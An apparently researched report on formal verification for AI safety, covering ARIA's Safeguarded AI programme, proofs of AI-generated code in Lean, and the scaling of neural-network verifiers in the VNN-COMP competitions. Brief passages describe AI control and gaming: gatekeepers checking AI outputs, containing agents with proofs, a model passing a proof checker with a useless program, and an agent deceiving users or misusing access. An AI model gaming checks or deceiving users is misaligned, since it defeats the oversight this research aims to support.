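Under the agreed terms, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has made at least three copies of a lock with a formally verified design and a proof that rules out mechanical picking. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts may study the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone made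 the locks, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

The bet was still open in mid-2026, with no sign of a lock and the first deadline at the end of December. Hatfield-Dodds's opponent had not conceded, but had put the probability of success below 10% because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. The break-even probability at these stakes is about 9%.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, we will learn little from the bet about whether such a lock is possible. That outcome would still be discouraging, since a lock is far simpler than a power grid. The discussion also showed how hard it would be to write the specification. Commenters soon asked what counts as picking, and whether using an electronic key with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would qualify.

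### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Mathematics also limits what verifiers can do. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. If safety is such a property, no verifier can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe.

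But a verifier does not have to work on every program. A loop that counts to ten obviously stops, and a programmer can write a more complicated program together with an argument for why it works. A gatekeeper can reject any program that comes without a proof. It will also reject some safe programs, which makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for a single run of an ordinary neural network, because the run always finishes after a fixed number of steps. The relevant limit is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no method is fast on every network. Particular networks can still be easy to verify, and engineers can look for designs that are.

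NP-completeness does, however, weaken the supporters' hope that AI will find the proofs. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long. Most complexity theorists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof. If they are right, even a far more intelligent AI could not find short proofs for those networks. The supporters therefore also need networks that have proofs of a manageable length.

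Two papers from 2025 make formal arguments specifically about safe AI. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is safe. It counts as AGI only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

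In the simplest version of their proof, an AI called A judges whether programs always stop. They construct a program that runs A on its own code. If A outputs "always stops", the program runs forever. If A outputs anything else, the program stops at once. A safe A can never output "always stops", because doing so would make that output false, so the program does stop. People who trust A can prove this, but A can never give the correct answer.

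The theorem is correct, but its definition of safety differs from the one in the guaranteed safe AI agenda. Dalrymple and colleagues want a limit on the probability of harm, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan's definition is close to soundness in a verifier. In effect, they show that a verifier people trust to be sound must fail to prove some things that people can prove. That is acceptable in a gatekeeper, because it is allowed to answer "don't know". Their definition of AGI is also very demanding, since a system that fails on one specially constructed program doesn't qualify. A second verifier that assumes the first is safe could approve that program, although there would be a similar program that the second could not approve.

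Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, where safety means that the probabilities are accurate. So supporters cannot dismiss the result just because their own guarantees are probabilistic. But this version, too, concerns the accuracy of a system's claims, not the harm its actions cause. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions of safety, trust and AGI might be compatible and still useful in practice.

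Young (2025) addresses the agenda's needs more directly in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. This counts against the most ambitious level in Dalrymple and colleagues' table, a specification of everything people might want. It counts much less against a rule that a grid's voltage must stay above a set level, which doesn't try to define harm. Young also reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. As with neural networks, this rules out a method that is fast in every case but leaves room for systems designed to be easy to check. He proposes verifiable physical limits that hold whatever the software does, an approach similar to Tegmark and Omohundro's plans for hardware.

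### Where the two camps disagree

Neither camp expects a proof covering all of a large language model's behaviour. They disagree about whether verifiers can scale to the smaller systems that would act on its behalf. Ammann's plan needs verifiable controllers that are good enough for real grids and supply chains. If verifiers can handle only toy versions of these, a gatekeeper will have to block most of what a capable AI proposes, or leave the job to a cautious backup.

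Supporters think AI will make proofs easy enough to produce routinely, but Hatfield-Dodds is concerned that replacing machine learning with explicit software would reduce performance. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, and developers would have to manage the risks of those tasks in some other way.

The widest disagreement is about world models and specifications. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) points out that a proof of correctness connects software to its specification, but not the specification to the world. Ammann thinks experts with AI assistants can write models cautious enough to be right and still precise enough to be useful. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt this for any system that deals with the open world, and Hatfield-Dodds says a working demonstration would convince him more than further argument.

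## The case for proving what AI produces

Some researchers would require proofs about what an AI produces, such as computer code, chip designs or plans for controlling machinery, without verifying the AI itself. This approach overlaps with guaranteed safe AI, which also allows a verifier to check only outputs, but its supporters mostly start with software, where disputes about world models are mildest. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with the more ambitious guaranteed safe AI agenda and has since moved much of its effort to proving outputs.

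### Why outputs are easier to verify

Many outputs have an exact specification, even though "safe behaviour" in general does not. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, gives the example of zlib, a compression library that almost every computer contains. A team used general-purpose AI to rewrite it in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software that checks every step of a proof with a small trusted core. They then proved that

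decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

This specification can be stated without defining harm or predicting human behaviour, but short specifications still need care. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this one, so anyone who wants smaller files has to specify that separately.

The second premise, also held in guaranteed safe AI, is that people can trust the checker without trusting the AI. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Why Lean?* that Lean has several independent kernels, the core programs that check proofs, so people can export a proof from one and check it with another. But in its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA warns that AI will search so hard for proofs that it will also find any flaws in the checkers. ARIA therefore lists proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

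The checker never reads the weights, so the difficulty of verification depends on the size and complexity of the output, not the size of the model.

In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and others searched for proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them against the approved specification. The proven properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Lean checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proofs rest on.

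The proofs apply to machine code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they do not assume that the translation from the original program was correct. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

Control plans are harder to verify than code because they need a world model like the one for the power grid. A proof about code needs only a model of the computer, which engineers built to a known design. Even that model takes work, because manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose. ARIA notes that ambiguities in these descriptions become apparent when two implementations disagree.

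### How ARIA's programme changed course

Dalrymple designed the original programme to answer three objections. One strand would build tools for writing world models and specifications, because critics said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. A machine-learning strand would test whether provably safe AI could compete with ordinary AI. The last strand was meant to show that organisations would use it. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

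He also hoped that the results would change how countries and companies compete over AI. His thesis includes a simplified game-theoretic model of their choices. In this model, they could reach a stable agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees if AI with guarantees could deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years. The agreement would be stable because no competitor would gain by breaking it alone.

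ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation an £18 million grant for the whole machine-learning strand, with applications due by 1 October 2025. But in November, Dalrymple said ARIA had cancelled the selection, and that he had thought it more likely than not that no team would be good enough to fund. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills the programme needed would soon appear in ordinary models anyway, which made a specialised team much less valuable.

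ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had originally aimed to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than offering a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA writes that AI progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for gatekeepers, because anyone who downloads a dangerous model can run it without one.

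In the second thesis, from May 2026, Ammann also concludes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper system has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. She moved the £18 million into tools that would let many AI agents write models and proofs together. An agent could add a theorem to the planned database only with a proof that the checker accepts. The programme ends in late 2027.

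The change of course supports the part of the original argument that predicted general-purpose AI would become good at finding proofs. But ARIA also cancelled the experiment that would have shown whether a provably safe controller can outperform an ordinary one. Ammann still intends to return to energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature, but critics will have to wait for a demonstration there.

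### What ARIA is funding now

ARIA argues that cybersecurity is a good place to start because attackers owe their advantage to the way people currently write software. Defenders have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses. But an attacker who can only send data to a program has to find an input that makes it do something its designers did not intend, so a proof that no such input exists would rule out the attack. Projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel and the American HACMS programme have already shown that small verified systems can withstand expert attack.

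One of ARIA's example targets involves WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between devices. Companies increasingly use networks built on it to control access to their internal systems. A separate program, the control plane, controls which devices can connect to each other, distributes encryption keys and cuts off devices that lose their authorisation. The specification would require that only authorised devices can discover or reach a resource. To prove this, a team would show that it is true at the start and that every enrolment, key change and removal keeps it true.

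Such a proof would rule out, for example, a stolen laptop keeping its access after an administrator revokes it. But the specification assumes that identities are issued correctly, so an attacker who tricked the company into giving them a valid identity could still get in.

ARIA set aside £20 million for this work and is funding eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The project teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the project teams spend the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target. ARIA includes the attackers because a proof may rest on an incomplete specification or leave out a real route of attack. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can inspect them.

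It is too early to judge the results. ARIA scheduled the first projects to begin on 1 September 2026, which leaves time for only one full cycle by early December. Its programme page describes the projects' targets rather than finished components. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists another proposal deadline on 31 October, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million available per team.

The older parts of the programme have mostly produced groundwork. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. Together, the projects are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. In one applied project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to build and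 test AI tools based on these models.

### Who else is trying this, and what they warn about

Several companies have reached similar conclusions without adopting ARIA's wider aims. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit that develops Lean announced a joint effort to verify Signal's protocol and code, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean*. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces the release of verified code for two cryptographic standards. AI agents wrote some of the proofs. Amazon also wants to apply proofs to agents. In *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up*, Knight (2026) reports that Amazon's security chief, Steve Schmidt, says proofs from a product called AWS Greenlight can verify how AI agents behave during an attack.

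Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI formalise some of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, call this an excellent way of finding bugs. But they say it does not yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think the main difficulty has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove.

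The cryptography company Succinct had the same experience. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the work exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. But the researchers found the trusted definitions harder to write than the proofs, partly because the AI's code worked but was hard to read. Readability matters most in the definitions, since people have to check those by hand. The Ethereum Foundation later described gaps in the formal verification of a Succinct system, including some that nobody had known about when the company announced that the system was verified.

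AI still needs human help with some proofs. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Lean FRO (2026) reports that new proof strategies required human insight.

These experiences complicate Dalrymple's hope that AI companies will use the toolkit to train models. He wants them to do so because a model can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, by practitioners who broadly support using AI for verification, warns that formal code can be sloppy too, and treats this as a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use formal proofs to train a superintelligence to reason well. For example, a model that produced the compression program that leaves files unchanged would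 earn full marks from the checker because its proof is valid, even though the program is useless.

### Verified outputs and unsafe agents

The main objection is still Hatfield-Dodds's, that verified outputs do not make a general-purpose agent safe. An AI that writes flawless software can still deceive its users or misuse the access they have given it. Many of its other outputs, such as advice about a relationship or a business decision, have no specification to check them against.

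Ammann replies that verified infrastructure makes society harder to harm. Such infrastructure has an advantage over gatekeepers because it does not require every AI developer to cooperate. A verified network boundary resists an attack from a stolen or openly available model as well as it resists one from a closely supervised model.

The protection this would provide depends on how attackers get in. ARIA's argument covers only attacks that work by sending data to software. It excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. So most of the current cost could remain even if all software were verified, although defenders could then concentrate on the other routes.

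Adoption is another difficulty. Ammann points out that operators are often slow to install fixes for known bugs because they have to keep old systems running. They would have the same trouble installing verified replacements, though a proof that rules out a whole class of bugs should make later fixes less frequent. ARIA therefore prefers components that fit into existing systems, and it treats adoption as the programme's ultimate test.

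Using formal verification to contain AI agents bears more directly on the safety of the agents themselves. A proof that an agent cannot leave its permitted part of a computer would hold whatever the agent was trying to do. But if the agent is allowed to send email, the proof would not stop it from sending a fraudulent one. The resilience argument is therefore a good reason to fund this work alongside research on making AI behave well, but not to do less of that research.

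### What the programme has not resolved

Ammann writes in the second thesis that the programme still has to watch whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She also doesn't know how quickly the methods will spread beyond cybersecurity, or whether that will justify another funding round in 2027. After the programme ends, somebody will have to maintain the open-source tools, and companies will have to use verified components without weakening the guarantees.

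Other open questions concern the people who rely on the proofs. Specifications contain choices about acceptable risk, and Ammann asks how the people affected can have a legitimate say in those choices. Dickson asks how anyone can tell that a proof matches the system in front of them. A regulator who cannot see a company's confidential details faces the same problem.

For physical systems, the AI's output may itself be a neural network, so verifying outputs does not always avoid the problem of verifying networks. Ammann accepts that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes instead to train a second network to help produce a proof that is much easier to check than to find.

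## How far verifiers of single neural networks scale

If a neural network controls a power grid, someone still has to verify that network. Since Reluplex in 2017, verifiers have progressed from handling networks with 13,000 parameters to handling a few with over 100 million. But the larger number is hard to interpret without knowing what the verifier had to prove about the network.

### Exact solving

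Reluplex turns verification into a system of equations and inequalities, with one variable for each ReLU's input and another for its output. At first, it leaves out the rule that the output must equal max(0, input). The remaining constraints are all linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can usually solve them quickly.

The solution will often break the ReLU rule for some units, for example by giving a unit an input of −2 and an output of 3. Reluplex repairs one such unit at a time and adjusts the rest of the solution to match. If the same unit keeps breaking the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into that unit's two cases. A solution that satisfies the rule for every unit is a counterexample, and if no case has such a solution, the property is proved.

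Splitting can be very slow, as the unfinished ACAS Xu checks showed. Newer verifiers avoid most of this work by computing approximate bounds first and splitting only when the bounds are too loose.

### Intervals and linear bounds

A very small network shows how the approximations differ. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x). The output is the first unit minus the second:

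f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is obviously always 0. A verifier that handles each unit separately does not have this information at the start.

Interval bounds take the least computation. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. As in Omohundro's x − x example, the method doesn't account for both units having the same input.

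Linear bounds keep some of that information by limiting each unit with straight lines in x. The best-known method of this type is CROWN, from 2018. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph is a bent line, so it lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints and above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

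Here l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Using the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second gives

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

The right-hand side is 1 − α at x = 1 and α at x = −1. Setting α = 1/2 minimizes the larger value, so f(x) is at most 0.5. By the same argument in reverse, f(x) is at least −0.5. The best linear bounds are therefore [−0.5, 0.5], half as wide as the interval bounds.

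The limits depend on the choice of slope, and with α fixed at 0 or 1 they would be [−1, 1] again. CROWN picks each slope by a simple rule. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes step by step with the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it has a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a range is easy to compute. If the limits show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit is decided and its line is exact, so only the other units need approximating.

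### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the remaining error. If the verifier splits the toy problem at x = 0, both units are decided in each half. They both output 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive. In the positive half, x − x cancels because the linear bounds still contain x, so the limits are exactly 0 in both halves.

The same split would tighten interval bounds less. For x between 0 and 1 they still give [−1, 1], and they narrow only in proportion to the width of the pieces. To prove that f(x) is at most 0.01, the verifier would have to cut the positive half into 100 pieces.

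Splitting takes a lot of computation when many units are undecided. Suppose a network has k separate inputs and adds up k copies of the toy function, one per input. The output is still always 0, but each copy the verifier has not yet split adds 0.5 to the upper limit. To prove that the output stays below 0.5, the verifier has to split every copy in every case, which makes 2ᵏ cases. Ten copies need 1,024 cases, and 30 copies need more than a billion. A person would notice that each copy cancels to 0, and a more sophisticated verifier might detect this too, but some networks are hard for every known method because the problem is NP-complete.

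α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won recent competitions, combines these ideas. The β refers to its method of using the conditions from each split to tighten the linear bounds. The verifier processes many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU), discards each case as soon as its bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. It also adds inequalities, called cutting planes, that rule out impossible combinations of unit states.

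*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much splitting contributes. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately left out splitting. It searched for counterexamples by following the network's gradients, then tried CROWN and α-CROWN once each. These simple methods found nearly as many counterexamples as the best verifier, α,β-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182), but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so splitting does not explain the whole difference.

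### What the competition measures

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Its organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance has a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. A tool gets 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier, 100 seconds for many image classifiers and 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu check. Each benchmark counts equally towards the final score, however many instances it has.

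Kaulen and colleagues report that seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox took the remaining places.

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. All 124 that it failed to solve were about image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from a benchmark set by the CORA team, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom. The overall rate is flattering because 1,080 of the instances came from the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

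An instance also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property being checked. Of the 2,575 results, 1,082 were counterexamples. In the CORA team's benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and 22 proofs.

The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular instances and all 245 extended ones. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 regular instances, 429 more than the third-placed tool, PyRAT. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the AI coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck in two months. The result shows that AI can already build a competitive verifier, although expert guidance was available, as Bak had co-written the earlier study of ACAS Xu collisions.

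The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| TLL (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 | 194 of 194 |
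| cGAN (image generation) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| CORA team's image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
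| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 (images) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

On the 16 benchmarks that were in the regular track both years, the number of unsolved instances fell from 124 to 94, with most of the drop on CIFAR-100. The comparison is approximate because VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers to generate instances from a random seed, so the instances can be easier or harder from year to year. The largest group of unsolved instances in 2026 was the 77 on small vision transformers, which had been in the extended track the year before.

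The competition's totals are hard to apply elsewhere because of how its problems are selected. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half the participants vote for it, which probably favours problems their tools can handle. But the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude every instance that basic CROWN could prove, so success rates on them understate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image.

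Most of the image specifications are also very limited. Each takes one image from a test set and requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from it by a small amount. A proof of this does not show that the network can recognise cats in general, or that it gives consistent answers around any other image.

### Why the largest network misleads

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. In both years, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 instances but left many instances unsolved for networks less than a thirtieth of VGG-16's size.

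The specifications partly explain this. Kaulen and colleagues say that they range from changing a single value in the image to changing all 150,528. VGG-16's first layer has about 3.2 million units, but a single changed value can affect at most 576 of them, because each unit takes input from only a three-by-three patch of pixels. The effect spreads in later layers, but most units keep the same state whatever the changed value is, so the verifier has few cases to check separately.

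The VGG-16 benchmark also had only 18 instances, and the verifier had an average of 20 minutes for each, compared with 100 seconds for a CIFAR-100 instance. The VGG-16 results are good evidence that verifiers can load a network of 138 million parameters and compute useful bounds for it, but they aren't evidence that verifiers can prove arbitrary properties of networks that size.

### What makes a network hard to verify

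How hard a network is to verify often depends more on the number of inputs that can vary than on the number of parameters. The largest TLL networks have 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. A verifier can cut the range of each input in half ten times and still have only about a million boxes to check. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-100 image, cutting each range in half once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Verifiers therefore have to split on hidden units instead, an approach that depends on few of those units being undecided.

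Larger perturbations leave more units undecided, which is why Katz and colleagues needed hours instead of seconds when they allowed perturbations ten times as large. Benchmark designers can make a problem solvable by choosing a small perturbation, but the proof may then be less useful. In MetaRoom, for example, the networks recognise objects in a room as a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances in 2026, but the camera moves only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A real robot moves much further between pictures.

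A benchmark called ReluSplitter isolates the effect of undecided units. Its creators, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, take a network and rewrite it so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided units. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between 0 and 2, so the unit is decided and simply outputs z. One could replace it with

1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z),

which also always equals z. Both new units are undecided, because z − 1 can be positive or negative. The new network behaves identically, but its linear bounds are looser. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the ReluSplitter instances. In 2026 it solved all 120 of a new selection. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the network represents its function as well as on the function itself. This supports the idea of designing networks to be verifiable, since engineers can sometimes make verification easier without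 changing behaviour at all.

The type of unit matters too. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, which saves memory but causes sudden jumps. In both years, tools in the competition found counterexamples for some instances but proved none of the specifications, though some of the unsolved ones may be false.

Memory is another limit. To bound 10,000 units in terms of 10,000 earlier ones, a verifier may have to store 100 million coefficients, and it needs a separate set of bounds for each case it is working on. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a method intended to reduce memory use by dividing the verification into smaller problems. The verifier looks for a condition on the values in the middle of the network. It proves that the first part of the network always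 satisfies the condition, and that the second part meets the specification whenever the condition holds. Together the two proofs cover the whole network, and neither needs all of it in memory. Finding a suitable condition is hard, because the second proof fails if the condition is too loose and the first fails if it is too tight. CoVeNN starts with a guess and refines it.

### Training networks to be verifiable

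For verification, how a network was trained can matter as much as its size. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers on the training examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs over every allowed perturbation of each image, and penalises the network if those bounds permit a wrong answer. The network gradually learns weights for which the bounds are tight.

Interval bounds are popular for this kind of training because they take little compute. If training relies on them entirely, the network has to be simple enough for even very loose bounds to work, which reduces its accuracy. A newer method, MTL-IBP, combines the interval penalty with a penalty on adversarial inputs found by an attack. This is less strict, so the network keeps more of its accuracy, but proving properties of the network then requires a stronger verifier.

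Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no allowed perturbation changes the classification.

| Images and largest change to each colour value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
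|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 is a test of sorting small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Networks trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% on it for about a decade. The networks trained to be verifiable against changes of 2/255, which people can't see, were about 10 to 12 percentage points less accurate. For changes of 8/255, the loss was nearly 40 points, and the verifier could certify only about a third of the images. Some of the loss comes from using smaller networks than the record holders, but most of it seems to come from making the networks verifiable.

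The wide network at 2/255 shows how verification can hold back progress. It is more accurate than the normal network but has a lower certified accuracy, perhaps because it is less robust or because the verifier could not settle 1,433 of its images. If all of those images were robust, its robust accuracy would be almost 75%, while the normal network's could be at most about 73%. Nobody can tell which network is more robust until a verifier settles those cases.

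A larger perturbation does not always make verification harder in practice. There were far fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, because training against larger perturbations produces simpler networks with tighter bounds. However, these networks are also much less accurate.

Kaulen made a competition benchmark from these networks, choosing ten images for each to include easy, hard and previously unsolved cases. The top three verifiers in 2026 were α,β-CROWN, which solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck, which solved 33, and NeuralSAT, which solved 20. In the original experiment, 2,994 runs across all six networks timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using nearly 35 days of computing in total.

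These results are more encouraging for developers of safety-critical controllers than they look, because a controller may have a handful of inputs instead of thousands and may lose much less performance when trained for verification. The current loss of accuracy would be hard to accept in a system that has to interpret images, since stable answers don't make a network safe if it misclassifies four in ten ordinary pictures.

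### When verifiers are wrong

Rounding, which kept Reluplex from giving a strict guarantee, is a problem for many other verifiers too. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million before adding the 1 gives 1. Different processors may add up a network's values in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

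In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine where they were found but not on the competition organisers' machine. They published two sets of results, one with strict checking and one that allowed an error of up to one millionth. NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place between the two sets.

On CIFAR-100 the effect was much larger. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV came first on this benchmark under strict checking. When the organisers applied the tolerance, they counted 19 of its proofs as wrong and its score dropped to zero. Rounding may not be the only cause, because NNV also includes a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

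Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests verifiers on specifications whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. In 2025, all 50 specifications were false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all of them, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Under strict checking, both tools earned points for these proofs. When the organisers allowed the tolerance, their wrong-answer counts rose by 12 and 18 respectively.

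However, a tolerance creates a different problem, because two tools could give opposite answers and both be counted as correct. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1, and its true maximum is 0.9999995. The specification holds, so a proof would be correct. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the input that produces this maximum would also be accepted as a counterexample.

In 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample with fixed software. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. A tool still received its points if the output was within 0.0001 of violating the specification, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their reference program also rounds. The check makes the results repeatable, but it can't determine which tool is right in the closest cases.

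In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected. A new tool, Agate, had 955 rejections, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. These totals include both false proofs and faulty counterexamples. Faulty counterexamples are much less dangerous because they are easy to check.

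False proofs can easily escape notice because the organisers detect one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The instances had been chosen so that attacks could not find counterexamples, so nothing in the competition shows whether the other 77 proofs are correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

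One remedy is to make the verifier produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. Suppose the specification for the toy network requires an output below 0.1. When x is positive, the two units output y₁ = x and y₂ = x. A counterexample would need y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y₁ − y₂ = 0, which would mean 0 ≥ 0.1, so no counterexample exists in this case.

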